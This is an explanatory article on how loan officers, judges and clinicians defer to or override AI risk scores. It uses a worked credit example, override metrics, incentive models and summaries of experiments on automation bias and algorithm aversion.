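# Human deference to AI risk scores in credit, insurance, security and public decisions

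## What it means to defer to a risk score

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical or AI model produces to estimate how likely a bad outcome is in one case. Lenders score applicants for the chance of default. Insurers score claims and the people they cover, courts score defendants for the chance of a new offence, benefit agencies score claims for fraud or error, and security teams score network events for the chance that each is an attack. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, wrote in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that the first credit scoring models were already more than 50 years old.

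Many of these organisations have a person look at the score and decide whether to act on it. A reviewer who accepts any score without judging the case adds only a signature and some delay. Such a reviewer can look much the same in the records as a careful one who works with a good model.

### From application to outcome

Suppose a self-employed courier asks a bank for $15,000 to replace a van. The courier and the figures are invented, but the steps follow *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examiners use to inspect credit card lenders. The chapter contains text dating from 2007.

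The bank first gathers inputs from the application and the credit report, including how the courier repaid earlier debts, current debts, and time at the same address and in the same work. A scorecard, the simplest kind of model, assigns points to each answer and adds them up. The modellers chose those points earlier by comparing past borrowers who repaid with past borrowers who did not. According to the FDIC, a normal sample has at least 1,000 of each, plus about 750 rejected applicants. The courier loses points for a short work history and scores 612.

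Most scores only rank people by risk, so a bank has to compare them with actual default rates before it can estimate how likely an applicant with a score of 612 is to default. To turn the ranking into decisions, the bank sets a cutoff, the score at which the recommended decision changes. Suppose management chose to approve applicants at 620 and above after weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses from extra bad loans. The recommendation for this applicant is then to decline. A bank willing to take more risk might have chosen 600 and approved the same person with the same score.

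Next a loan officer opens the file. The bank statements show that the courier's income drops every January and recovers by March, three years running. The officer can follow the recommendation or override it, which means making a decision that departs from the one the score recommends. (Approving the courier would be a low-side override; bank supervisors count these separately from high-side overrides, where an officer declines someone with a passing score.)

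In the last step, the bank learns whether the courier repays, but only if it made the loan. Model builders make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them to find out would cost too much. The bank therefore sees its wrong approvals as losses, but it usually can't identify its wrong declines.

### Where the person stands

Reviewers can go wrong with a score in two ways. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the officer declines a courier who would have repaid. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as would happen if the courier had forged the bank statements and the officer did not check them because the fraud software raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence of both errors from older, non-AI automation in settings such as aviation.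 Which error to worry about depends a good deal on where in the process the organisation puts the reviewer.

A bank can act on the score without human review. The courier's 612 misses the cutoff, and the bank sends a refusal within seconds. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that 91% of the loans enabled by Upstart, a US lending platform, in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention from the company. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* reports that the online lender OppFi gave an auto-approval rate of 79% for its fourth quarter. Both figures describe approvals, so they don't show how many declined applicants had a person look at their file. Without a reviewer, the bank makes a commission error every time the recommendation is wrong, and it has nobody to notice a problem for which the model has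 no input.

A person can instead confirm each recommendation. The officer sees the score, the word "decline" and the courier's file, and has to agree or disagree. The main risk is a commission error, in which the officer accepts a wrong recommendation because agreeing takes less work than building a case against it.

Some banks send an application to an officer only if its score falls in a middle band, say 600 to 640. The officer then knows that the score was close to the line. Omission errors occur outside the band, where the score looks most decisive. An applicant at 560 whose credit report contains somebody else's bankruptcy never reaches the officer, and neither does a skilled fraudster at 750.

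Triage goes further by ranking or filtering cases so that only some reach a person, or some reach one sooner. Suppose the bank runs a fraud score over every application and its investigators have time for the top 40 each day. If the courier's file ranks 41st, nobody investigates it, whatever it contains. Omission is again the main danger, and it is harder to see because the investigators never accept or override a score on the files they don't review. The flag can still lead them to make commission errors on the 40 files they do open.

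*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for such arrangements. A human is in the loop when approving each decision, on the loop when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and over the loop when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. A person can hold any of these positions without being able to do much in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits oversight into monitoring, which is knowing what the system is doing and where it may be failing, and intervention, which is having the power and means to change it. Triage removes monitoring for every file below the line. An officer who can see that a score of 612 understates the courier's creditworthiness, but who has no authority to approve the application, cannot intervene.

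### Deference and its neighbours

A person defers to a risk score when they follow its recommendation without letting their own judgment affect the decision. Suppose a courier applies for credit and receives a failing score. An officer who signs the refusal without opening the courier's bank statements defers. So does an officer who reads them and thinks the courier is creditworthy, but signs anyway because they always refuse applicants with failing scores. An officer who reads the statements and refuses because the drops in winter income are worrying agrees with the score but does not defer to it.

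Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats that contradiction as a necessary part of the concept. If a loan officer follows a score that wrongly predicts default, and nothing in the file points towards repayment, the officer has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. The officer must also have been realistically able to recognise the contrary evidence, which rules out cases where an unreasonable workload made checking impossible. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person attends to it but follows the output anyway.

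Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with a case close to our courier's. A loan officer tentatively judges that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, then sees a high-risk label. The officer knows that the system's data contained too few gig workers but defers anyway, citing the system's generally good record. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the officer had a specific reason to distrust this score, and that being unsure does not remove that reason, even when the system has a good record. This seems right. They also make the charge of bias depend on the decision proving incorrect, which is less convincing, because the reason for doubt was just as good whether or not the applicant would have repaid. They accept that deferring can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people.

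Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is discounting a model's advice even though the model is more accurate than one's own judgment. A loan officer who saw the model miss one large default last month and now trusts instinct on every file may well be showing it.

Appropriate reliance means following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It describes what officers do in each case, so asking them whether they trust the score does not measure it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

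### Two officers, thirty overrides each

Suppose the bank must approve or decline each of 1,000 applications, and suppose we know which applicants would repay. The score correctly recommends approving those who would repay and declining those who would default in 900 cases, and is wrong in the other 100. Two officers each review all the applications and override 30 recommendations. Because each decision has only two options, every override either corrects an error in the score's recommendation or introduces a new one.

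| | Officer A | Officer B | Nobody overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 28 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right scores overridden | 2 of 900 | 27 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 926 | 876 | 900 |

Officer A improves on the score by 26 decisions. Officer B makes it worse by 24, so the bank would do better without B's overrides. Three of B's 30 overrides hit a wrong score, which is what we would expect if B had picked files at random, since one score in ten is wrong. Yet both officers agree with the score 97% of the time, so a report that lists only override rates would not show the difference between them, and a manager who only demanded more overrides could easily get more like B's. The OCC named "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found, but it also told banks to review how overrides perform, which is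 more useful to know.

The example also shows why frequent agreement with a score is poor evidence of deference. An officer who never made a mistake would override the score on 100 files and agree with it on the other 900. Real officers should agree more often than that, because some scores are wrong for reasons they can't find in the file, such as an illness the borrower will have next year.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) provides a formula for how strong the evidence ought to be before a checker steps in. It concerns people correcting statements in AI-assisted work, but it carries over to loans:

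$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{score right})}{\Pr(\text{score wrong})} \times \frac{\text{what is at stake if the score is right}}{\text{what is at stake if it is wrong}}$$

β* is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence would be if the score were wrong than if it were right. "At stake" means the difference in value between handling such a case correctly and incorrectly. With 900 right scores, 100 wrong ones and equal stakes, β* is 9. The courier's seasonal income justifies an override only if such a pattern is at least nine times as common among wrongly scored applicants as among rightly scored ones. If leaving a wrong score in place does three times as much damage as overriding a right one, β* falls to 3. If the model improves until it is right 99 times in 100, with equal stakes, β* rises to 99, so a careful officer has good reason to override less often.

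### Measures that can tell the officers apart

Unlike the override rate, two shares taken together measure how well an officer distinguishes wrong scores from right ones: the share of wrong scores overridden and the share of right scores followed. Officer A overrides 28% of wrong scores and follows 99.8% of right ones, while officer B overrides 3% and follows 97%. Neither share is enough alone, because an officer could reach 100% on the first by overriding everything or on the second by overriding nothing.

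Counting correct decisions is not quite enough either. Imagine an Officer C who overrides 60 wrong scores and 34 right ones. C also ends with 926 correct decisions, level with A, but catches more than twice as many of the model's errors and upsets 17 times as many of its good recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about this kind of case, and proposes signal detection theory as the remedy. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. The formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets them out, are

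$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where H is the share of wrong scores overridden, F is the share of right scores overridden, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity d' comes to about 2.3 for A, 2.0 for C and exactly 0 for B. A and C are similarly good at spotting errors, but A's criterion is 1.7 and C's is 0.8, so C acts on much weaker evidence. Whether the bank should prefer A or C depends on what each kind of mistake costs it.

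None of this shows whether the score changed anybody's mind. To find that out, we need to compare the officer's final judgment with a first judgment recorded before the score appears. Suppose A had recorded a first judgment for all 1,000 files. Among the 100 files with wrong scores, A's first judgment was right in 40; A kept it in 28 of those and gave it up in 12. Among the 900 files with right scores, A's first judgment was wrong in 100; A switched to the score in 98 of those and kept the first judgment in 2. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the standard measures, and the results for A are as follows.

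- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the score: 110 of 140, or 79%.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and a right score in which the person switches: 98 of 100, or 98%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgment and a wrong score in which the person holds firm: 28 of 40, or 70%.

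Of A's 110 switches, 98 corrected a mistake, so the high switch fraction of 79% mostly reflects improvements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends three benchmarks, all of which can be calculated from the same records: the person alone (840 correct), the model alone (900), and the best possible combination of the two (940, if A always chose correctly when they differed). With 926 correct, A achieved most of the possible improvement over working alone.

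In practice, switching to an AI's judgment can hurt more often than it helps. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which helped 29 times and hurt 38 times.

Data from doctors also show the gap between agreement and influence. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw AI advice, and then decided again. In one, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Their final decisions matched its advice in 71% of cases, but they switched to its answer in only 3%. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. They agreed with the AI in 72% of cases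 and switched to its answer in 19%, though the 19% is a rough figure because the study used only 12 images. Accuracy alone could explain most of the agreement in the MRI study. The radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, and two judges that accurate, answering yes-or-no questions independently, would agree on about 67% of cases.

Banks rarely have the records to repeat these calculations. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before they saw the advice. But an officer who opens a file with 612 already at the top leaves no first judgment to compare. The two shares instead require knowing which scores were wrong, and the bank can never learn that from the declined courier's file. An organisation that wants these numbers has to create the evidence deliberately, for instance with blind samples (randomly chosen cases that a reviewer decides without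 ever seeing the score) or planted errors (test cases with a known wrong score, mixed in among the real ones).

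## Why checking fades, and when deferring is right

A loan officer who checks every score carefully in January may check hardly any by December. Researchers have attributed this change to limited attention, the officer's incentives, the decay of unused skills, and a lack of feedback. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. The officer may also have noticed that the score is usually right and sensibly stopped questioning it.

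### Attention under a reliable aid

In research on automation, complacency means that people detect fewer faults when a machine does the work than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. An officer who has to phone applicants, chase documents and also watch for bad scores will probably attend to the calls rather than the scores. Experts became complacent as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Heavy workload can't be the only cause, though, because a later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting heart traces.

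*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described the problem in industrial control rooms. Vigilance experiments showed that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour. Operators were commonly made to keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A loan officer can likewise tick a box to confirm having read a file without taking in what it says.

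If attention is the problem, officers will miss errors even while they are trying to find them, and they will miss a larger share as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so verifying output can take more effort as the output gets more accurate.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the inattention. Some think people use the automated answer to save mental effort, while others think people trust the system more than its record warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues, who favour the effort-saving view, found only a relatively weak link between believing that computers decide better and making commission errors. A bank that accepts the effort-saving view would put the contrary evidence next to the score, where officers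 could read it in seconds. If overtrust were the cause, showing officers the model's past mistakes should help more.

### What a check is worth to the officer

Economists can explain the fading without any lapse of attention. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits checks a score when

$$p \times q \times G > c$$

where p is the model's error rate, q is the chance that a check catches an error, G is what the reviewer gains from a catch, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes $4 worth of the officer's time and catches half of all errors, and a catch is worth $200 to the officer in bonus and reputation. Checking then pays only when the error rate is above 4%. If a missed error costs the bank $5,000, the bank wants checks whenever the error rate is above 0.16%. Between those two rates, the officer has no reason to do what the bank needs.

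| Model's error rate | Value of a check to the officer | Value of a check to the bank | Does the officer check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $250 | Yes | 50 |
| 5% | $5 | $125 | Yes | 25 |
| 3% | $3 | $75 | No | 30 |
| 2% | $2 | $50 | No | 20 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $2.50 | No | 1 |

When the model improves from 10% to 2% error, the officer stops checking. The bank is still better off than before, because 20 errors get through per 1,000 files instead of 50, but checking would have caught 10 of those 20, saving $50,000 at a cost of $4,000. A smaller improvement can leave the bank worse off. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% and the officer stops checking, more errors get through, and the bank loses $21,000 per 1,000 files even after saving the cost of the checks. At 0.1% error, checking costs more than it saves, so the bank is also better off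 without it.

The table leaves out blame. If the officer overrides a decline and the courier defaults, the officer can be blamed for the loan. Had the officer accepted the decline, nobody could have shown that it was a mistake. If an applicant with a passing score defaults, the officer can point to the score. Suppose checking leads the officer to override 1% of correct scores, and the blame for each of these overrides costs the officer $300. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile then rises from 4% to about 6.8%.

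People do respond to pressure to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors who want to prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. These doctors can get a reputation as overprescribers and may lose their licence. Neither group shows automation bias, because neither overestimates the system. An organisation can produce the same behaviour by requiring a long written justification for every override and none for agreement.

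### Paying for vigilance

Officers could be paid more for getting decisions right, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

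In the loan example, suppose the bank pays a fixed reward for every correct final decision. A check changes the decision only when the score is wrong and the officer notices, so it raises the chance of earning the reward by p × q. A $4 check is therefore worthwhile to the officer only if the reward is at least $4 divided by p × q, which is $80 at a 10% error rate and $400 at 2%. But the bank also pays the reward when the score was already right, so at a 2% error rate it would spend about $396 per file to get a $4 check done. Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under any such linear scheme. More sophisticated schemes slow the growth, possibly to the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer doesn't mind risk, but no scheme that depends only on the accuracy of final decisions keeps the payment bounded.

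Paying only for caught errors looks much cheaper. At a 2% error rate, the bank would pay a $400 bounty about once in 100 files, or $4 a file on average. But it would have to know which overrides corrected a mistake, and it can't know that for anyone it turned down. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead, so the bank knows the right answer in advance and decides how often errors occur.

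Bastani and Cachon also suggest making the AI's weaknesses predictable. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of 1,000 applicants, but its error rate is 11% for the 100 who are self-employed and 1% for the other 900. An officer who knows this has good reason to check the self-employed applicants, even though checking everyone would not be worth the effort.

This argument assumes that reviewers calculate whether checking is worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5) that checked AI drafts by looking up lines in company statements. When told the true error rate, they checked more as that rate rose, though not exactly as the paper's theory predicted. At a 5% error rate, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30 minutes, so the two options were nearly equal, and 54% of the reviewers checked every line.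 This is weak evidence about loan officers, who have careers to protect and usually have to guess the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats misjudgments of the AI's ability as a main influence on effort. An officer who believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 6% will stop checking too early, by the officer's own standard.

There is some evidence from people that accountability matters. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues found fewer commission and omission errors when participants had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. That is hard to explain by attention alone. But incentives don't give reviewers more time. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, however motivated the reviewers are.

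### Unused skill and missing outcomes

Bainbridge thought that monitoring would also weaken operators' ability to take over. Operators learn about a process only by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall that knowledge less easily the less they use it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Similarly, a bank that introduces a score starts with officers who spent years judging files unaided, but their replacements will have learned on files that already show a score.

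In the cost-of-checking formula, lost skill lowers q, the share of errors that an officer's checks catch. If q falls from a half to a quarter, checking is worthwhile only above an 8% error rate, so the officer checks less and gets still less practice. This explanation predicts a slow decline over years, worst among new staff, that a bigger bonus would not quickly reverse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She was writing about industrial plants, however, and credit judgment may decay faster or slower than the skills needed to run a plant.

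Practice helps only if people find out how their decisions turned out, and lenders don't see whether the applicants they declined would have repaid. Suppose the score approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and declines 300, and nobody overrides it. If 35 of the approved applicants default and 65 of the declined applicants would have repaid, the model is wrong in 100 cases, or 10%, but the officer can see only the 35 defaults. An officer who assumes that the declines were right will put the error rate at 3.5%. In the earlier example, that rate is just low enough to make checking seem pointless, but at the true rate checking would be well worthwhile.

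Overrides fill only part of this gap. Suppose the officer approves 10 of the 300 people with failing scores, and 9 repay. This does not show that the cutoff is too strict, because the officer picked those 10 for their reassuring bank statements, and the other 290 may be different. An officer who wrongly believes that couriers are bad risks and declines them all learns even less, because no courier gets the chance to repay. Bail judges have the same problem, since they learn whether the defendants they release return to court, but not whether those they jail would have. On this account, experience alone should not make reviewers much better at spotting wrongful declines, even if they are attentive and well paid.

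### The record of statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave reasons to doubt that an officer's checks are worth having in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered roughly 20 studies that compared trained clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as success in training and reoffending. The rules did about as well or better in every study except possibly one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. More experienced judges did not close the gap.

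Such comparisons are harder in court because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail decisions in New York City, where the law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. In their simulations, following the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. Those results relied on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. To avoid such estimates, they also ran a check that started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose behaviour they could observe, and used the model to select which of them to jail. This achieved the same reduction in failures to appear as stricter judges did, with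 fewer additional people jailed.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports an even wider gap in medicine. The company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Hospitals would normally send the very hard cases to specialists, and the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. But specialists don't usually review routine emergency cases, and a gap of 33 percentage points there is hard to dismiss.

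Given this record, the person who overrides the score bears the burden of proof. If Officer A, in the earlier example of 1,000 files, had insisted on every first judgment, the bank would have made 60 fewer correct decisions than by following the score alone. A was useful only because A deferred to the score in most disagreements and chose well when to override it. For a reviewer who can't choose well, following the score every time is the better policy, and checking less over time may be sensible.

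### What a less accurate reviewer can add

A reviewer can be less accurate than the model on average and still know a relevant fact that is missing from the model's data. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor who goes to the cinema most weeks will go tonight. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we are right to ignore the formula. Loan officers come across similar facts, such as a letter showing that the bankruptcy on a credit report belongs to somebody else.

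But people too often think they have found a broken leg, a fact that justifies overriding the score. Grove and colleagues found that people predicted less well relative to formulas when they had interviews to go on, and the New York judges saw defendants in person, which the model could not. The letter about the bankruptcy would easily pass the nine-to-one test that the courier's evidence had to meet, but a good impression in person probably would not.

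Reviewers can also help by making different mistakes from the model, even if they have no information beyond what the model uses. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 files and an officer, working alone, is right on 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 260 files, which include 80 of the model's 100 errors. The bank should not simply adopt the officer's answer on these files, because the model is right on 180 of them. But by reviewing all 260 thoroughly, it could find most of the model's errors while reopening about a quarter of its cases. If instead the officer is wrong on every file the model gets wrong, plus 100 more, they disagree on only those 100, and the model is right on all of them. The officer is just as accurate as before, but reviewing the disagreements would find none of the model's errors. An officer who learned the job by watching the score may well come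 to repeat the model's mistakes.

Changed conditions are another reason to keep people checking. A credit score reflects past borrowers, so it can go wrong when a large local employer closes or fraudsters find a new trick, and losses on bad loans take months to appear. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which credit scores rarely do. If the error rate climbs from 2% to 8%, checking would pay for itself again, but officers who stopped checking at 2% would have trouble noticing the rise. The bank therefore needs some checking while errors are rare, even if the average check finds nothing, so that it can detect an increase.

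### Reasons owed to the person affected

Accuracy may not be the only thing that matters. Jovchevski and colleagues regard a reviewer who never looks at the contrary evidence as negligent, and they think one who looks and defers anyway goes wrong in another way. In their example, software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that it has irregular, spiky edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and judges that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software has more authority. Jovchevski and colleagues count this as a failure of self-government because the radiologist acts against a belief they still hold.

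They concede that this argument does not cover a reviewer who is merely unsure and trusts the system more. Such a person may be consistent, and a single error is no reason to abandon a generally reliable tool. They reply that trust must eventually respond to evidence. Someone who keeps giving up correct judgments for incorrect ones, and never trusts the system any less, is no longer really revising their beliefs. That is plausible, but it requires the reviewer to learn which judgments were correct, and a loan officer often can't.

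Their argument about duty is stronger because it does not depend on the officer being right. Organisations keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that somebody can justify each decision by the facts of the case. An officer who says that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually reliable has given a reason to trust the system, but none that is specific to this applicant. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) asks whether applicants can still understand, question and reshape the decisions made about them.

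Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, where the stakes are much higher than in a van loan. A scorecard can also provide some reasons, such as that a short work history lowered the courier's score. But it can't consider the courier's reply that the history is short because of an illness that is now over. Somebody has to be able to hear that and change the decision. If nobody can, the officer's signature misleads the courier about how the decision was made. Jovchevski and colleagues even argue that an error made through deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a system that openly had the authority to decide.

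## Laboratory experiments with wrong scores

Experimenters know the right answer to every case in advance, so they can tell which decisions were mistakes, which a bank can't do for the applications it declines. They can also give the same cases to people with and without the advice. Comparing the two groups shows how often a wrong recommendation led people to make a mistake they would not have made alone.

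### Cockpits, forecasts and loan applications

The first experiments simulated flying. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better than those who also had the computer. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a similar comparison, in which the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. People missed problems when the aid failed to report them.

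Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) later found that people may ignore good advice from a statistical model. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), their participants moved about 45% of the way from their own estimate to an algorithm's. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice in general. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a review of this literature, concludes that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable. Non-experts seem especially ready to take it.

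In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people can tell good advice from bad, which neither result above shows. They used the two decisions closest to this subject, pretrial release and lending. Members of the public, recruited online, predicted outcomes with the help of a risk score. Participants could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Professional judges and loan officers might do better.

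### Bankers who mostly ignored the AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. They trained models to predict how well each applicant had done.

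Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

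Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time, but they followed it far less often than that. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. People with an AI earned no more than people without one. Participants also gave the fair AI no more weight than the generic one.

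The generic AI nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. Even a weak influence can do this. In an invented example, a lender compares 1,000 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each a man and a woman, and its AI always prefers the man. Officers working alone would choose the woman 520 times, but with the AI they choose her 470 times. The lender now favours men, even though its officers override the AI often enough (in 47% of cases) to seem independent of it.

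Gaudeul and colleagues call the behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This fits the usual definition, since following the AI paid better. But someone who knowingly gives up money to avoid discriminating has not misjudged the AI. Avoiding discrimination can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants discounted the fair AI just as much. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, says in its summary that overseers were as likely to follow one AI as the other. This is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they followed both faithfully.

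The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. They complained that in their own jobs they got too little feedback to know whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

### An AI that got worse in steps

The bankers' AI performed equally well throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people notice when a good system breaks. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that, according to the instructions, had been 96% accurate in validation.

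In fact the researchers had set the advice by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so participants must have rejected some of its good advice. In the last block its advice was always wrong, and they went along with it in the other 42% of cases, though some of those would have been mistakes anyway. Half the participants had to record a judgment before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first judgments did not fall significantly. Tiredness or harder recordings therefore can't explain much of the decline.

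Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The experiment by Schlicker and colleagues gives no sign that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helped participants resist bad advice, though the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, participants who judged first were right in 52% of cases, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, a gap of that size in one block could be chance, so it does not show that judging first does harm.

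Schlicker and colleagues tentatively explain why it did not protect people. Participants' confidence in their own first judgments fell faster than their trust in the AI. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may well conclude that their own hearing is at fault.

### Missed cancers and shifted estimates

The heartbeat AI classified every recording. Screening software usually marks only what looks suspicious, so the main danger is an omission error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examine 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, using a commercial AI only the second time. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be wrong on 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and marking something suspicious in 14 cases without cancer.

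Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers did better with the AI on the cases that it wrongly marked, with the median reader correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though it displayed three prompts.

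Automation bias can explain the first result but not the second, since readers who trusted the prompts should have cleared fewer healthy women. The readers may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would lower both kinds of recall. The drop was larger where the AI had marked nothing, 32 percentage points against 18, so the absence of marks probably mattered as well. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

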